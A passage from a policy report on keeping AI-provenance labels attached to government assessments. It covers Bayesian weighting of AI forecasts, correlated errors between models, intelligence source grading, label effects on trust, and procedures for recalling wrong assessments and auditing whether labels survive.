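China's labeling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, deal more directly with copying. AI services must put a visible notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of generated text, and a hidden label in the file's data with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. If a service lets users download, copy or export the result, the file must contain the visible notice. This labels the text as it leaves the chat window, where the gas report lost most of its provenance.

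Users can ask for a version without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labeling it, and the service must then keep records for at least six months. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell readers when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

These rules also apply to services for the public, so an organization that develops an AI tool and uses it only internally is generally outside them. An official who uses a public chatbot may receive labeled text, but the measures do not specify how to preserve the label in an internal summary. They prohibit malicious removal, which probably does not include an aide dropping the label while shortening nine pages to one.

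Therefore, neither the EU nor China requires a label that stays with a particular judgment on its way to the minister. This is the label the trade ministry most needs, so it has to write that rule itself.

### Choosing between signed records and words

Signed records are most useful where one organization controls the software at both ends and nobody needs to edit the file. The ministry's chat tool could sign each answer, together with the prompt and the list of inputs, as soon as the model finishes. If people disagreed a year later about whether the model or the analyst wrote "likely", the signed copy would show what the model wrote, provided the office had kept the means to check the signature. California's police agencies could sign the AI's first draft of a report in the same way. A defense lawyer could then confirm that nobody had altered the draft since the software saved it.

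The final PDF is also a good candidate for content credentials. An embassy that received the port report from a third party could use them to check that it was the trade ministry's version and that nobody had removed the source descriptor. An embassy official who received only a quoted sentence could not make these checks.

A small office may not need content credentials for either task. It could save the model's answer, with a hash and the date, in a log that staff cannot edit. The log would lack the standard format and trusted certificates of content credentials, but these matter mainly when outsiders have to check the file. The office would also avoid the work of managing signing keys and replacing expired certificates.

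Between the saved answer and the final PDF, the office needs to state the provenance of the analysis in words. Analysts paste, merge and rewrite text at this stage, and a credential would either break or record only that somebody had edited the document. Emails, one-page summaries, minutes and spoken briefings also need the provenance stated in words. So does any fact that should affect the minister's decision, because a minister will not open a validator to find it.

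Watermarking is worth switching on if the ministry runs its own model and the feature costs little, because it may help trace long passages pasted without a label. The ministry could also test long reports from outside if it has access to a detector. A positive result is a good reason to phone the author and ask what the AI did, but a negative result provides no information about the report.

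## How much weight to give a machine-made assessment

When a label reaches the minister intact, the minister still has to decide how much to believe the port forecast. The model's record on similar ports is a better guide than its use of the word "likely", because a model may use that word too freely.

### One warning, heard three times

Suppose one in ten ports with similar troubles has closed within a month. The ministry has now tested the model on past cases. It warned of a closure in 80 percent of the cases where the port did close and in 20 percent of those where it stayed open. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these figures:

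odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the warning comes when it is true divided by how often it comes when it is false, which here is 80/20, or 4. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, so one warning changes the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent (4/13). The minister has good reason to worry more, but the port will probably stay open, despite the model's warning that it was "likely" to close.

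How much the minister should discount a warning depends on this ratio. A model that warned before 95 percent of closures and gave false alarms at 5 percent of ports that stayed open would have a ratio of 19, and its warning would raise the probability of a closure to 68 percent. If a model warned equally often in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the minister should ignore its warnings.

Now suppose the minister hears the forecast from the trade ministry and the transport ministry, then reads it in a newspaper. If the minister treats these as three independent warnings, the odds become 64 to 9 (4 × 4 × 4 = 64), or a probability of 88 percent. But if all three come from one model run, the correct probability is still 31 percent.

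### A second model that shares the first one's errors

A cautious official might also ask another company's model. Suppose the second model agrees with the first in 90 percent of the cases where the first is right and in 60 percent of those where the first is wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 troubled ports.

| | Ports that close | Ports that stay open | Chance of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
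| All ports | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The first model warns | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Both warn, with shared errors | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| Both warn, if their errors were independent | 64 | 36 | 64% |

The second warning raises the probability from 31 to 40 percent. An official who assumed the models were independent, with the same error rates, would put it at 64 percent.

To detect the problem, the ministry has to run both models on the same past cases and count how often they are both wrong on the same case. Testing each model separately would not reveal it. In this example the second model also warns before 80 percent of closures and at 20 percent of open ports, so on its own it looks exactly as good as the first.

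Running the second model is still worthwhile because its result may differ. If the first model warns and the second does not, the probability falls back to 10 percent. But the second model catches only 72 of the first model's 180 false alarms, whereas an independent model would catch 144.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The two models' errors in this example have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they are always wrong together. This is close to what researchers have measured. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A common formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

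n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So the three companies' models gave little more independent evidence than one. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Changing supplier made little difference, since errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open models was much lower (0.07). Adding five of these weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's independent evidence, but its majority vote was still less accurate than that of the three leading models above.

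Earlier models showed the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but agreement on a plausible wrong answer is just as misleading.

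In a test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult orthopedic and other clinical cases, and most of the systems chose the same wrong plan on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases. The benchmark deliberately collects cases that are hard for AI, so it shows how systems fail together but not how often they do.

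The evidence on predictions like the port forecast comes from older models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that the event would happen. Some of that correlation was unavoidable, because two sensible forecasters who each give an event a 30 percent chance will be wrong by the same amount if it happens, without sharing any fault. The shared tendency to overestimate is more worrying for a ministry that asks several models whether a port will close.

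Asking one model the same question repeatedly helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated the error in small models' numerical estimates into random variation between repeated answers and each model's typical error on a question. Averaging repeated answers removes the random variation but leaves the typical error, which correlated between models at 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure.

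Agreement between models is sometimes good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that it could identify correct reasoning better than a specialized checking model, but could not flag a mistake that the whole panel shared. How often models share mistakes also varies by subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models got the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems wrong, but at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. The ministry therefore has to measure how correlated the models' errors are on questions about ports, rather than rely on a figure from another field.

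A panel of models that hardly ever disagree is a rough warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61 percent of questions. If 20 models nearly always agree, either the questions are easy or the models share their errors. Readers can't tell from a unanimous answer to a single question whether the models are all right or all wrong.

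### Why readers count one source several times

People make the 88 percent mistake even when they have the information to avoid it. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating related evidence as independent. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested for it with a task in which nobody had a motive to mislead.

In one experiment, several computers each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate of an unknown number. Participants saw the first computer's estimate directly. They saw the others only through intermediaries, each of which reported the average of the first estimate and one other. If the four estimates were 20, 8, 10 and 10, a participant would see 20, 14, 15 and 15. Averaging those gives 16, but the first computer's 20 is part of all four numbers. A participant who works out the original estimates and averages them gets 12.

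Enke and Zimmermann found a median of 0.68 on a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete neglect. In the example, that would mean an answer of about 14.7. Participants who saw independent estimates scored close to zero, so arithmetic was not the main difficulty. With higher pay, the median was still 0.65, but the median error disappeared in a simpler version of the task. Drawing people's attention to the shared source also changed their beliefs substantially.

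Written claims have a similar problem. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), people were as confident in a conclusion when all its support came from one primary source as when it came from several independent ones.

These participants were not ministers and had no advisers, but they had far clearer information about shared origins than most ministers get, so ministers are unlikely to spot the overlap unaided. It is safer to state the overlap beside the claim than to leave readers to find it in two sets of endnotes.

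An analyst can make the same mistake with their own opinion. If the analyst and the model both used the shipping agent's notice and both predict a closure, their agreement is only partly independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the two opinions as fully independent, and shows that this does no harm only if the person and the AI have no evidence in common. The analyst should therefore adjust their view only for what the model found that they did not already know.

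### The two-part intelligence grade

Intelligence services have long had a way to state how much to trust a report. The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, gives each report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can yet judge. The number grades the information's credibility, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information that nobody can judge. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

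The separation is useful because the quality of a source doesn't determine whether a particular report is true, but officers find it hard to maintain. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that officers' ratings of reliability and credibility were strongly correlated, and Samet found in 1975 that officers gave credibility most of the weight. The categories are also vague. "Usually reliable" has no agreed percentage, so two officers can use the same letter for very different records. Irwin and Mandel (2019) discuss reports that most sources receive B2, a grade that sounds favorable without exposing the officer to much blame.

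An officer can too easily give a language model's claim a credibility rating of 1 by accepting a second model's agreement as confirmation, much as analysts accepted a second asylum seeker's account as support for Curveball. A single reliability letter also cannot describe a model that summarizes shipping notices well but forecasts closures badly.

For the port, the ministry should grade the shipping agent as the source and describe the model as the method. The agent might deserve a B for news about tug crews. The model's untested forecasts would start at F, which means "unknown", not "bad". Each new version should start at F too, and stay there until someone tests it.

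### Grading a model by its record on one task

Once the ministry has tested the model, it can replace the letter with two numbers. Overall accuracy alone can mislead. The port model is right in 80 percent of cases. Only one port in ten closes, so a program that always answered "the port will stay open" would be right in 90 percent of cases, but it would never predict a closure.

Suppose the ministry's test covered 100 past cases, with these results:

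| | The port closed | The port stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| The model warned | 16 | 16 |
| The model did not warn | 4 | 64 |
| Share with a warning | 80% | 20% |

The test includes 20 closures in 100 cases, twice the usual 10 percent, because a random sample would have contained too few. This does not affect the two rates, but the ministry must start from 10 percent when it applies them.

With only twenty closures in the test, the standard 95 percent range for the likelihood ratio is wide, from about 2.5 to 6.5. The probability after one warning could therefore reasonably be from 21 to 42 percent. Reporting it as "about 30 percent, from a small test" is more honest than reporting 31 percent.

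The model may also have read about the old closures in training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the Metaculus questions as likely leaks because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Without those questions, GPT-4o's average squared error rose from 0.183 to 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The increase exaggerates the effect of leaks, since removing only correct answers is bound to make a score worse. A ministry can avoid the problem by testing on events that happened after the model's training data ends, though it may have to wait for enough of them.

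Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure both accuracy and shared mistakes. The ministry can do this with the same 100 cases. If it runs a second model on them and that model repeats ten of the first model's 16 false warnings, the ministry knows not to treat the two models as independent.

The analyst should do this arithmetic rather than leave it to the minister. The finished text might read, "An AI model predicts that the port will close by 3 April. Given its record, we put the chance at about 30 percent (based mainly on one source; P-17)."

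### Too much trust and too little

Readers who count the AI's evidence only once can still give it the wrong weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone did better than the people using it.

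Kong and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.285. If the minister gave the port warning that little weight, its likelihood ratio would shrink from 4 to about 1.5 (4 to the power of 0.285), and the probability would rise from 10 percent to only 14 percent.

Whether such an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a closure would cost the ministry €5 million. The ministry could avoid this loss by diverting ships now for €1 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of closure is above 20 percent. If it is too late to divert them, the ministry could rent berths elsewhere for €3 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 60 percent.

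| How the minister reads the evidence | Chance of closure | Divert for €1 million? | Rent berths for €3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning, correct weight | 31% | Yes | No |
| One warning, a quarter of the weight | 14% | No | No |
| One warning counted three times | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| Two models, shared errors allowed for | 40% | Yes | No |
| Two models treated as independent | 64% | Yes | Yes |

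Excess suspicion leads the minister to skip a precaution worth taking, and double-counting leads the minister to pay for one that is not.

The two errors can also cancel out. A minister who counted one warning three times but gave each a quarter of its proper weight would arrive at about 27 percent, close to the correct 31. If an adviser then persuaded the minister to trust the model fully, without mentioning that the three reports had one origin, the estimate would jump to 88 percent. Kong and colleagues find more generally that undertrust can compensate for correlation neglect. Organizations that train staff to trust a good model should therefore also trace its reports.

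People also trust machines too much in other settings. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, began with studies of aviation, medicine and the military. According to the review in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are particularly likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, as a minister's staff do in a crisis. Expertise may not prevent excess trust, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

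Sensible reliance on AI is sometimes hard to tell from deference. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed to an experiment on managing patients' care, in which physicians scored 34 percent without AI and 41 percent with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent. The physicians did better with GPT-4, but they seem to have added nothing to its answers. If a hospital recorded such cases as a doctor's opinion supported by an AI's, it would be counting one opinion as two.

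### What an AI label does to readers' judgment

A useful label would lower readers' trust in weak AI work more than in strong AI work. The evidence suggests that a bare "AI-generated" label often does not do this. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes earlier research in which the label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. Those researchers thought readers took the label to mean AI had produced everything without supervision. A minister might read "AI-assisted" the same way, which is another reason to specify what the AI did.

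Other experiments change only the stated source. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher, a moderate effect, when it was labeled "Expert" than when it had no label. This implies that people could rate an AI forecast higher if it carried a senior official's name, even though the forecast would be no better.

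Professionals' opinions of advice are also linked to who they think wrote it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice from an AI and from human experts without knowing which was which. They could not tell the two apart, and on balance they preferred the AI's advice. Yet about 94 percent preferred whichever advice they thought came from an expert. That belief may have shaped their preference, or they may have assumed that an expert wrote the advice they liked.

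Labeling text as AI-generated may affect what people do less than what they say about the text. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* attributed advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. After allowing for other factors, the stated source explained about 3 percent of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1 percent of the variation in whether they thought someone should take it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made text about a policy seem less accurate and less interesting, but had no statistically significant effect on support for the policy. A minister could call an AI forecast doubtful and still act on it.

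When only some items carry a warning label, readers also give the unlabeled ones more credit, even after researchers have explained the labeling policy, according to the review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). The same review describes an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, in which calling a profile AI-written reduced trust only if people thought they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. How much a label lowers trust can therefore change as more of an office's reports carry it, even if the AI's accuracy stays the same.

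None of these experiments tested ministers who had been shown a measured error rate, and nobody measured whether the closer scrutiny in the British CETaS exercise made officials' judgments more accurate.

### When the AI is better than the expert

The case against labels is strongest where AI already outperforms the people who read them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (22 October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that can ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the correct diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored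 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) similarly reported that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians.

Suppose a label leads doctors to replace the system's diagnosis with their own in one complex case out of five, without being able to tell which of its diagnoses are wrong. Accuracy would fall from 83 to about 74 percent (0.8 × 83 + 0.2 × 36). The label is meant to protect patients, but it would lead to nine more wrong diagnoses in every 100 complex cases, so a hospital that hid the system's role might do better.

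But the harm in this example comes from a discount that ignores the system's record. If the system performs as well in the hospital as in the test, doctors should not discount its diagnosis at all, and should usually give it more weight than their own. The label can support this by including the test result, as in "AI diagnosis; correct in 83 percent of complex test cases". A doctor who disagrees should then need a specific reason, such as a symptom missing from the system's input.

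The hospital would still have to check that the record applies. Microsoft tested the system on simulated cases and compared it with individual physicians, not specialist teams. It plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

Even if the hospital gives an AI's diagnosis full weight, it needs to know where the diagnosis came from. A doctor who wants a second opinion needs one that does not repeat the first system's errors, and *ClinEdge* suggests that another company's system may repeat them. If the doctor saw the AI's answer before forming a view, the patient's record should show that too, so that the next doctor does not mistake the two opinions for independent ones. If engineers later find that an update made the system miss a particular disease, the hospital has to identify every patient whose diagnosis relied on that version, including those whose doctors signed the result as their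 own.

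## Recalling wrong assessments and testing whether labels survive

A ministry that finds a mistake in a forecast also has to trace everyone who relied on it. Suppose that on 12 March the transport ministry's analyst phones the shipping agent again and learns that only one of the port's five tug companies owes its crews wages. The agent had written this in the original notice, but the data vendor's software mistranslated "the crews of one company" as "the tug crews". With four companies still working, the port can stay open. The main evidence for forecast P-17 was wrong, and the forecast has already reached two ministries, the prime minister's office and a group of shipping companies.

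### Six steps, with and without a lineage record

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) gives US agencies fixed terms for such cases. In a "substantive revision", the agency changes the content of a report that otherwise stands. In a "substantive recall", which P-17 needs, the agency withdraws a report because of serious concerns about its information, source or judgments.

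| Step | With a lineage record | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the error | An official compares the saved translation with the original notice | Someone has to find out which notice the model read |
| Find every document derived from it | One search lists P-17, both ministries' reports, two summaries and the warning to shipping companies | Staff search for the port's name, read every result and miss any reworded copy that leaves the name out |
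| Mark the original and each descendant | Staff put "withdrawn" at the top of each file and beside the forecast | Staff mark the trade ministry's report and whatever else they found |
| Notify recipients, including those briefed aloud | Distribution lists and minutes show who read or heard the forecast | The ministry emails its own readers and asks them to pass the message on |
| Re-issue what still stands | Each office corrects its own document | Offices that never hear of the error correct nothing |
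| Obtain acknowledgment | The ministry checks replies against a list of names | The ministry cannot tell how many replies are missing |

The search should start from the mistranslated notice, because starting from P-17 would miss any report in which an analyst used the same translation without a model.

Errors are harder to confirm when people dispute them. In February, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them, and the agency said they fell short of its standards and were not independent of political considerations. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, objected in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that intelligence professionals must make such judgments. A ministry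 can avoid some of these disputes by publishing the evidence of the error with the recall, because readers can then check some errors themselves, as anyone who reads both languages can with a mistranslation.

Withdrawing every document that used the notice would go too far, as a study of medical evidence shows. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched forward through 82,398 citations from 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews, studies that pool earlier results, that had used the trials' data. When they recalculated 3,902 pooled results without those trials, 8.4 percent changed direction and 16 percent gained or lost statistical significance. Most results held up, but the only way to know which ones was to redo the calculation. Results that pooled only a few trials were the most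 likely to change. In the port case, the port authority's figures on pilot bookings are still valid even though the forecast is not.

ODNI requires agencies to notify all recipients of the original report and to name someone responsible for making sure staff act on recall notices. It does not require recipients to reply. A ministry should ask recipients to confirm where they sent the forecast and whether any decision depended on it, because a read receipt shows only that someone opened the notice.

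### Readers who see the correction

People tend to keep using a claim after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect." Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, had 365 people read 12 short news messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders. Three of the four groups later read a correction, and they blamed the paint and cylinders about a third as often as the group that read no correction. But 23 to 28 percent of those who read a correction remembered it and still blamed the paint or cylinders in at least one answer.

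Some of the corrections attributed the false claim to a lie or an honest mistake, but the explanation made no measurable difference. In a second story, about a van crash, every kind of correction worked much better, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the subject.

In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that false claims still had a small influence, on average, after they were corrected (a correlation of 0.05). Corrections worked less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times or when the correction came late. All three apply to the port forecast, which had a ministry's name on it, appeared in several documents and went uncorrected for nine days. They also found that corrections work better when they come from whoever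 made the false claim. The adviser who briefed the minister should therefore deliver this correction in person, and the note-taker should add it to the minutes.

The wording of a correction also affects how well it works. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, gave 74 students pairs of short news articles. In some pairs, the second article only gave a new cause for the event. In others, it first reminded readers of the original cause and said that investigators had ruled it out. Reliance on the original cause averaged 0.70 out of 1 without a correction, 0.55 with the new cause alone and 0.49 with the reminder. With the reminder, 53 percent of answers mentioned the change, up from 32 percent. The students answered soon after reading, so the study does not show whether the benefit lasts for months.

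A recall notice should therefore repeat the withdrawn claim and give readers something to put in its place:

> **Substantive recall: forecast of port closure (P-17).** On 3 March we reported that the port was likely to close to commercial ships by 3 April. We withdraw that forecast. A translation error made a pay dispute at one tug company look like a dispute at all five. We now put the chance of closure at about 10 percent, the usual rate for ports with similar troubles. Please delete the forecast from your documents. By noon tomorrow, please also tell the office named below who received it from you and whether any decision relied on it.

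Under ODNI's rules, agencies must put the type of notice first in the subject line and reuse the original report's number where possible. They must also explain the reason for the notice, tell recipients what to do and name a contact.

Stamping "withdrawn" above the old text may not stop readers from relying on it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Of those who were told beforehand that the video was a deepfake, 47 to 56 percent still judged the person guilty because of the video, as did about half of those who believed the warning. The people and events were fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were judging. Still, moving the old forecast to an archive and putting the corrected text in its place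 is safer than leaving the old forecast readable under a warning.

### Readers who never see it

Scientific journals have been retracting papers for decades, but many later readers apparently never learn of the retractions. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 7,813 retracted biomedical papers and found 13,252 passages citing them after the year of retraction. Only 722 of those passages (5.4 percent) acknowledged the retraction.

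Telling people directly did not measurably help in the largest test. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups. They sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited articles in one group, and none about the other. Over the following year, articles in both groups received new citations at about the same rate. Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 80.6 percent had been unaware of the retractions, though recipients answered only about one email in 16.

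The emails went to people who had already cited the articles, but new citations could come from anyone. A ministry's recall notice has the same limit, because it reaches people who read the report last month and not an analyst who finds it in a search next year. Marking the original report would warn that analyst, though even journals often fail to mark retracted articles. *Visibility of retractions* found that 52 of 233 retracted articles (22 percent) were still available with no mention of the retraction.

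Delay probably makes matters worse. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 analysis of 172 papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted or attached other notices to many of them, on average five years after publication, but this had little effect on citations. An outside expert doubted that the result would hold for other authors. Some earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider review also found that citations fell after a retraction.

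Publicity can help a retraction get noticed, though an ordinary port forecast will never get as much of it as Andrew Wakefield's notorious paper linking vaccination with autism. *The Lancet* fully retracted that paper in 2010. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, the share of works citing it that noted a retraction rose from 38.2 percent in 2005–2010 to 71.7 percent in 2011–2018.

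Documents further down the chain are the hardest to correct. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that found 161 citations to papers that had relied on one retracted paper. Twenty-three of those citations used information from the retracted paper without citing it. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5 percent of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

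The evidence suggests that an office should spend more effort on finding copies of a wrong assessment and the people who read it than on perfecting the notice. Most people who saw a correction in the experiments relied on the false claim much less, but corrections in journals often seem never to have reached the people who needed them.

### Withdrawn text in AI tools

Many office AI tools answer questions from stored documents. Software splits the documents into passages, indexes them and gives the model those that best match the question. A recall notice is a separate document, so an analyst who asks in April whether ships can use the port may get an answer based on the old forecast. The model will probably reword the forecast and may leave out P-17. The error then starts spreading again from a document dated after the recall.

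To prevent this, the office has to remove the forecast and any documents derived from it from both the shared folder and the index. It should also delete saved AI summaries and stored copies of the index. ODNI's *Revision Recall* defines a machine-readable format for a recall's title, type, date, reason and required action. A ministry could use similar data to make its search software skip withdrawn reports. Staff should then ask the tool about the port in several ways to see whether the old forecast still turns up.

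The office cannot rely on the model to identify withdrawn texts. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three downloadable models on 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models wrongly described 82 to 88 percent of the papers as not retracted. All three were wrong about the same 125 papers, so asking a second model would seldom have exposed the error. A model that searches the web can do better if it checks for retractions, but it could not find a recall that exists only in a ministry's email.

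### A fault in one model version

The mistranslation affected reports based on one notice, but a fault in a model can affect every office that uses it. Suppose one version of a model sometimes reads the date 03/04 as 4 March when the writer meant 3 April, and six offices have used that version for 300 judgments. All 300 are suspect at first, even if only 15 are wrong.

If the source records include the model version, staff can find the 300. If they also include the inputs, staff can pick out the judgments that relied on dates in that format, perhaps 40. At half an hour each, checking those 40 takes 20 hours, compared with 150 for all 300. Without version numbers, the offices would have to check everything they had made with any AI tool in that period, and would still miss any undeclared use.

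ODNI's official terms cover products that an agency has decided to revise or recall, but not products it only suspects are wrong. The ministry therefore needs another mark, such as "under review", for the 40 judgments. It should first check the ones that could affect a decision in the next few days.

### Tracing claims back from briefings

An office can find out how often labels disappear by tracing a random sample of claims from senior briefings. A reviewer from outside the office picks the claims, including some from the minutes of spoken briefings. For each claim, the reviewer asks the author for the source, opens it and repeats the process until the trail reaches the evidence or stops. The reviewer records what AI did, whether the briefing still carried the label and how many separate origins the claim had. If the trail stops, the reviewer records the claim as "untraceable", because counting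 it as human work would hide lost labels.

A small audit can find no lost labels even when some are being lost. If 5 percent of labels were being lost, a sample of 60 AI-made claims would contain no losses about 5 percent of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). An auditor who finds no losses in that sample can therefore say only that the true loss rate is probably below about 5 percent. Showing with similar confidence that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 claims without a loss.

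Only claims that AI helped to make count towards these totals. If the auditor samples 60 claims of all kinds and AI helped to make 12 of them, finding no losses is compatible with a loss rate as high as about 22 percent. The claims must also be independent, because 60 claims from ten briefings by the same aide mostly test that aide's habits.

Tracing back from briefings takes the auditor longer than following AI answers forward from the chat tool's log, but it can catch what staff wrote with other tools, none of which appears in that log.

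### Planting known statements

An exercise can measure more precisely how well labels survive, because the organizers know where each statement came from. They have an AI tool write harmless statements. After checking that the statements are true, the organizers label them in the usual way and put them into ordinary drafts. They then look for the labels after each handoff.

As in the gas example, small losses compound. If 95 percent of labels survive each handoff, 81 percent remain after four handoffs. If 80 percent survive each handoff, only 41 percent remain after four.

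Suppose 40 planted statements reach the minister's briefing notes. The organizers exclude any statement that an editor cut entirely, because readers never saw it and so couldn't misjudge it.

| Handoff | Labels left | Share kept at this handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting into a draft | 39 of 40 | 98% |
| Merging with another report | 38 of 40 | 97% |
| Cutting to one page | 27 of 40 | 71% |
| Writing the briefing notes | 26 of 40 | 96% |

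Overall, 65 percent of the labels survive, an average of about 90 percent per handoff, but most of the losses happen when someone cuts the report to one page. If that step kept 97 percent of the labels, about 89 percent would reach the minister, compared with only 71 percent if the office perfected the other three steps instead. The overall rate is uncertain because it is based on only 40 statements, and its 95 percent range is roughly 50 to 78 percent.

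The statements should be true because they may spread beyond the exercise. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin disease called bixonimania. She wanted to trace how language models process and distribute information, Smithsonian magazine reports. According to Futurism, chatbots were describing the disease as real within weeks, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the team's fake studies. A ministry should keep its exercise off the public web, and a senior official should hold the full list and have the power to stop the exercise. Staff should know that such exercises take place, but not when.

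At the end, the organizers can recall all 40 statements to test the recall procedure without waiting for a real mistake. They can measure how long staff take to find every copy, count the acknowledgments, and check a week later whether the office's AI tool still repeats any of the statements.

### Signs of failure a manager can see

Between audits, a manager can look for signs like these, although each may have an innocent explanation.

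| Sign | Possible failure | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A team declares no AI use, but the tool logs show heavy use | Staff are leaving labels off | They use the tool only for routine email |
| A report cites "multiple sources" that share one origin | Nobody traced the sources | Some of them added evidence of their own |
| Many source records date from the day before an audit | Staff wrote them from memory | A file transfer changed the dates |
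| A summary sounds more certain than the report behind it | Someone dropped a qualification | The author had new evidence |
| A new report repeats a recalled claim | A copy or search index survived the recall | The report discusses the error |
| An office that issues hundreds of reports has no recalls in a year | Nobody is looking for errors, or staff correct them quietly | The reports rarely make claims that anyone could prove wrong |

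Even if the logs show little AI use, staff may be using chatbots on their own phones. Managers should be careful about setting targets for lost labels or recalls, because an office that starts auditing its briefings will probably report more failures in its first year than one that never checks. If managers punish that office, others will have a reason not to audit theirs.
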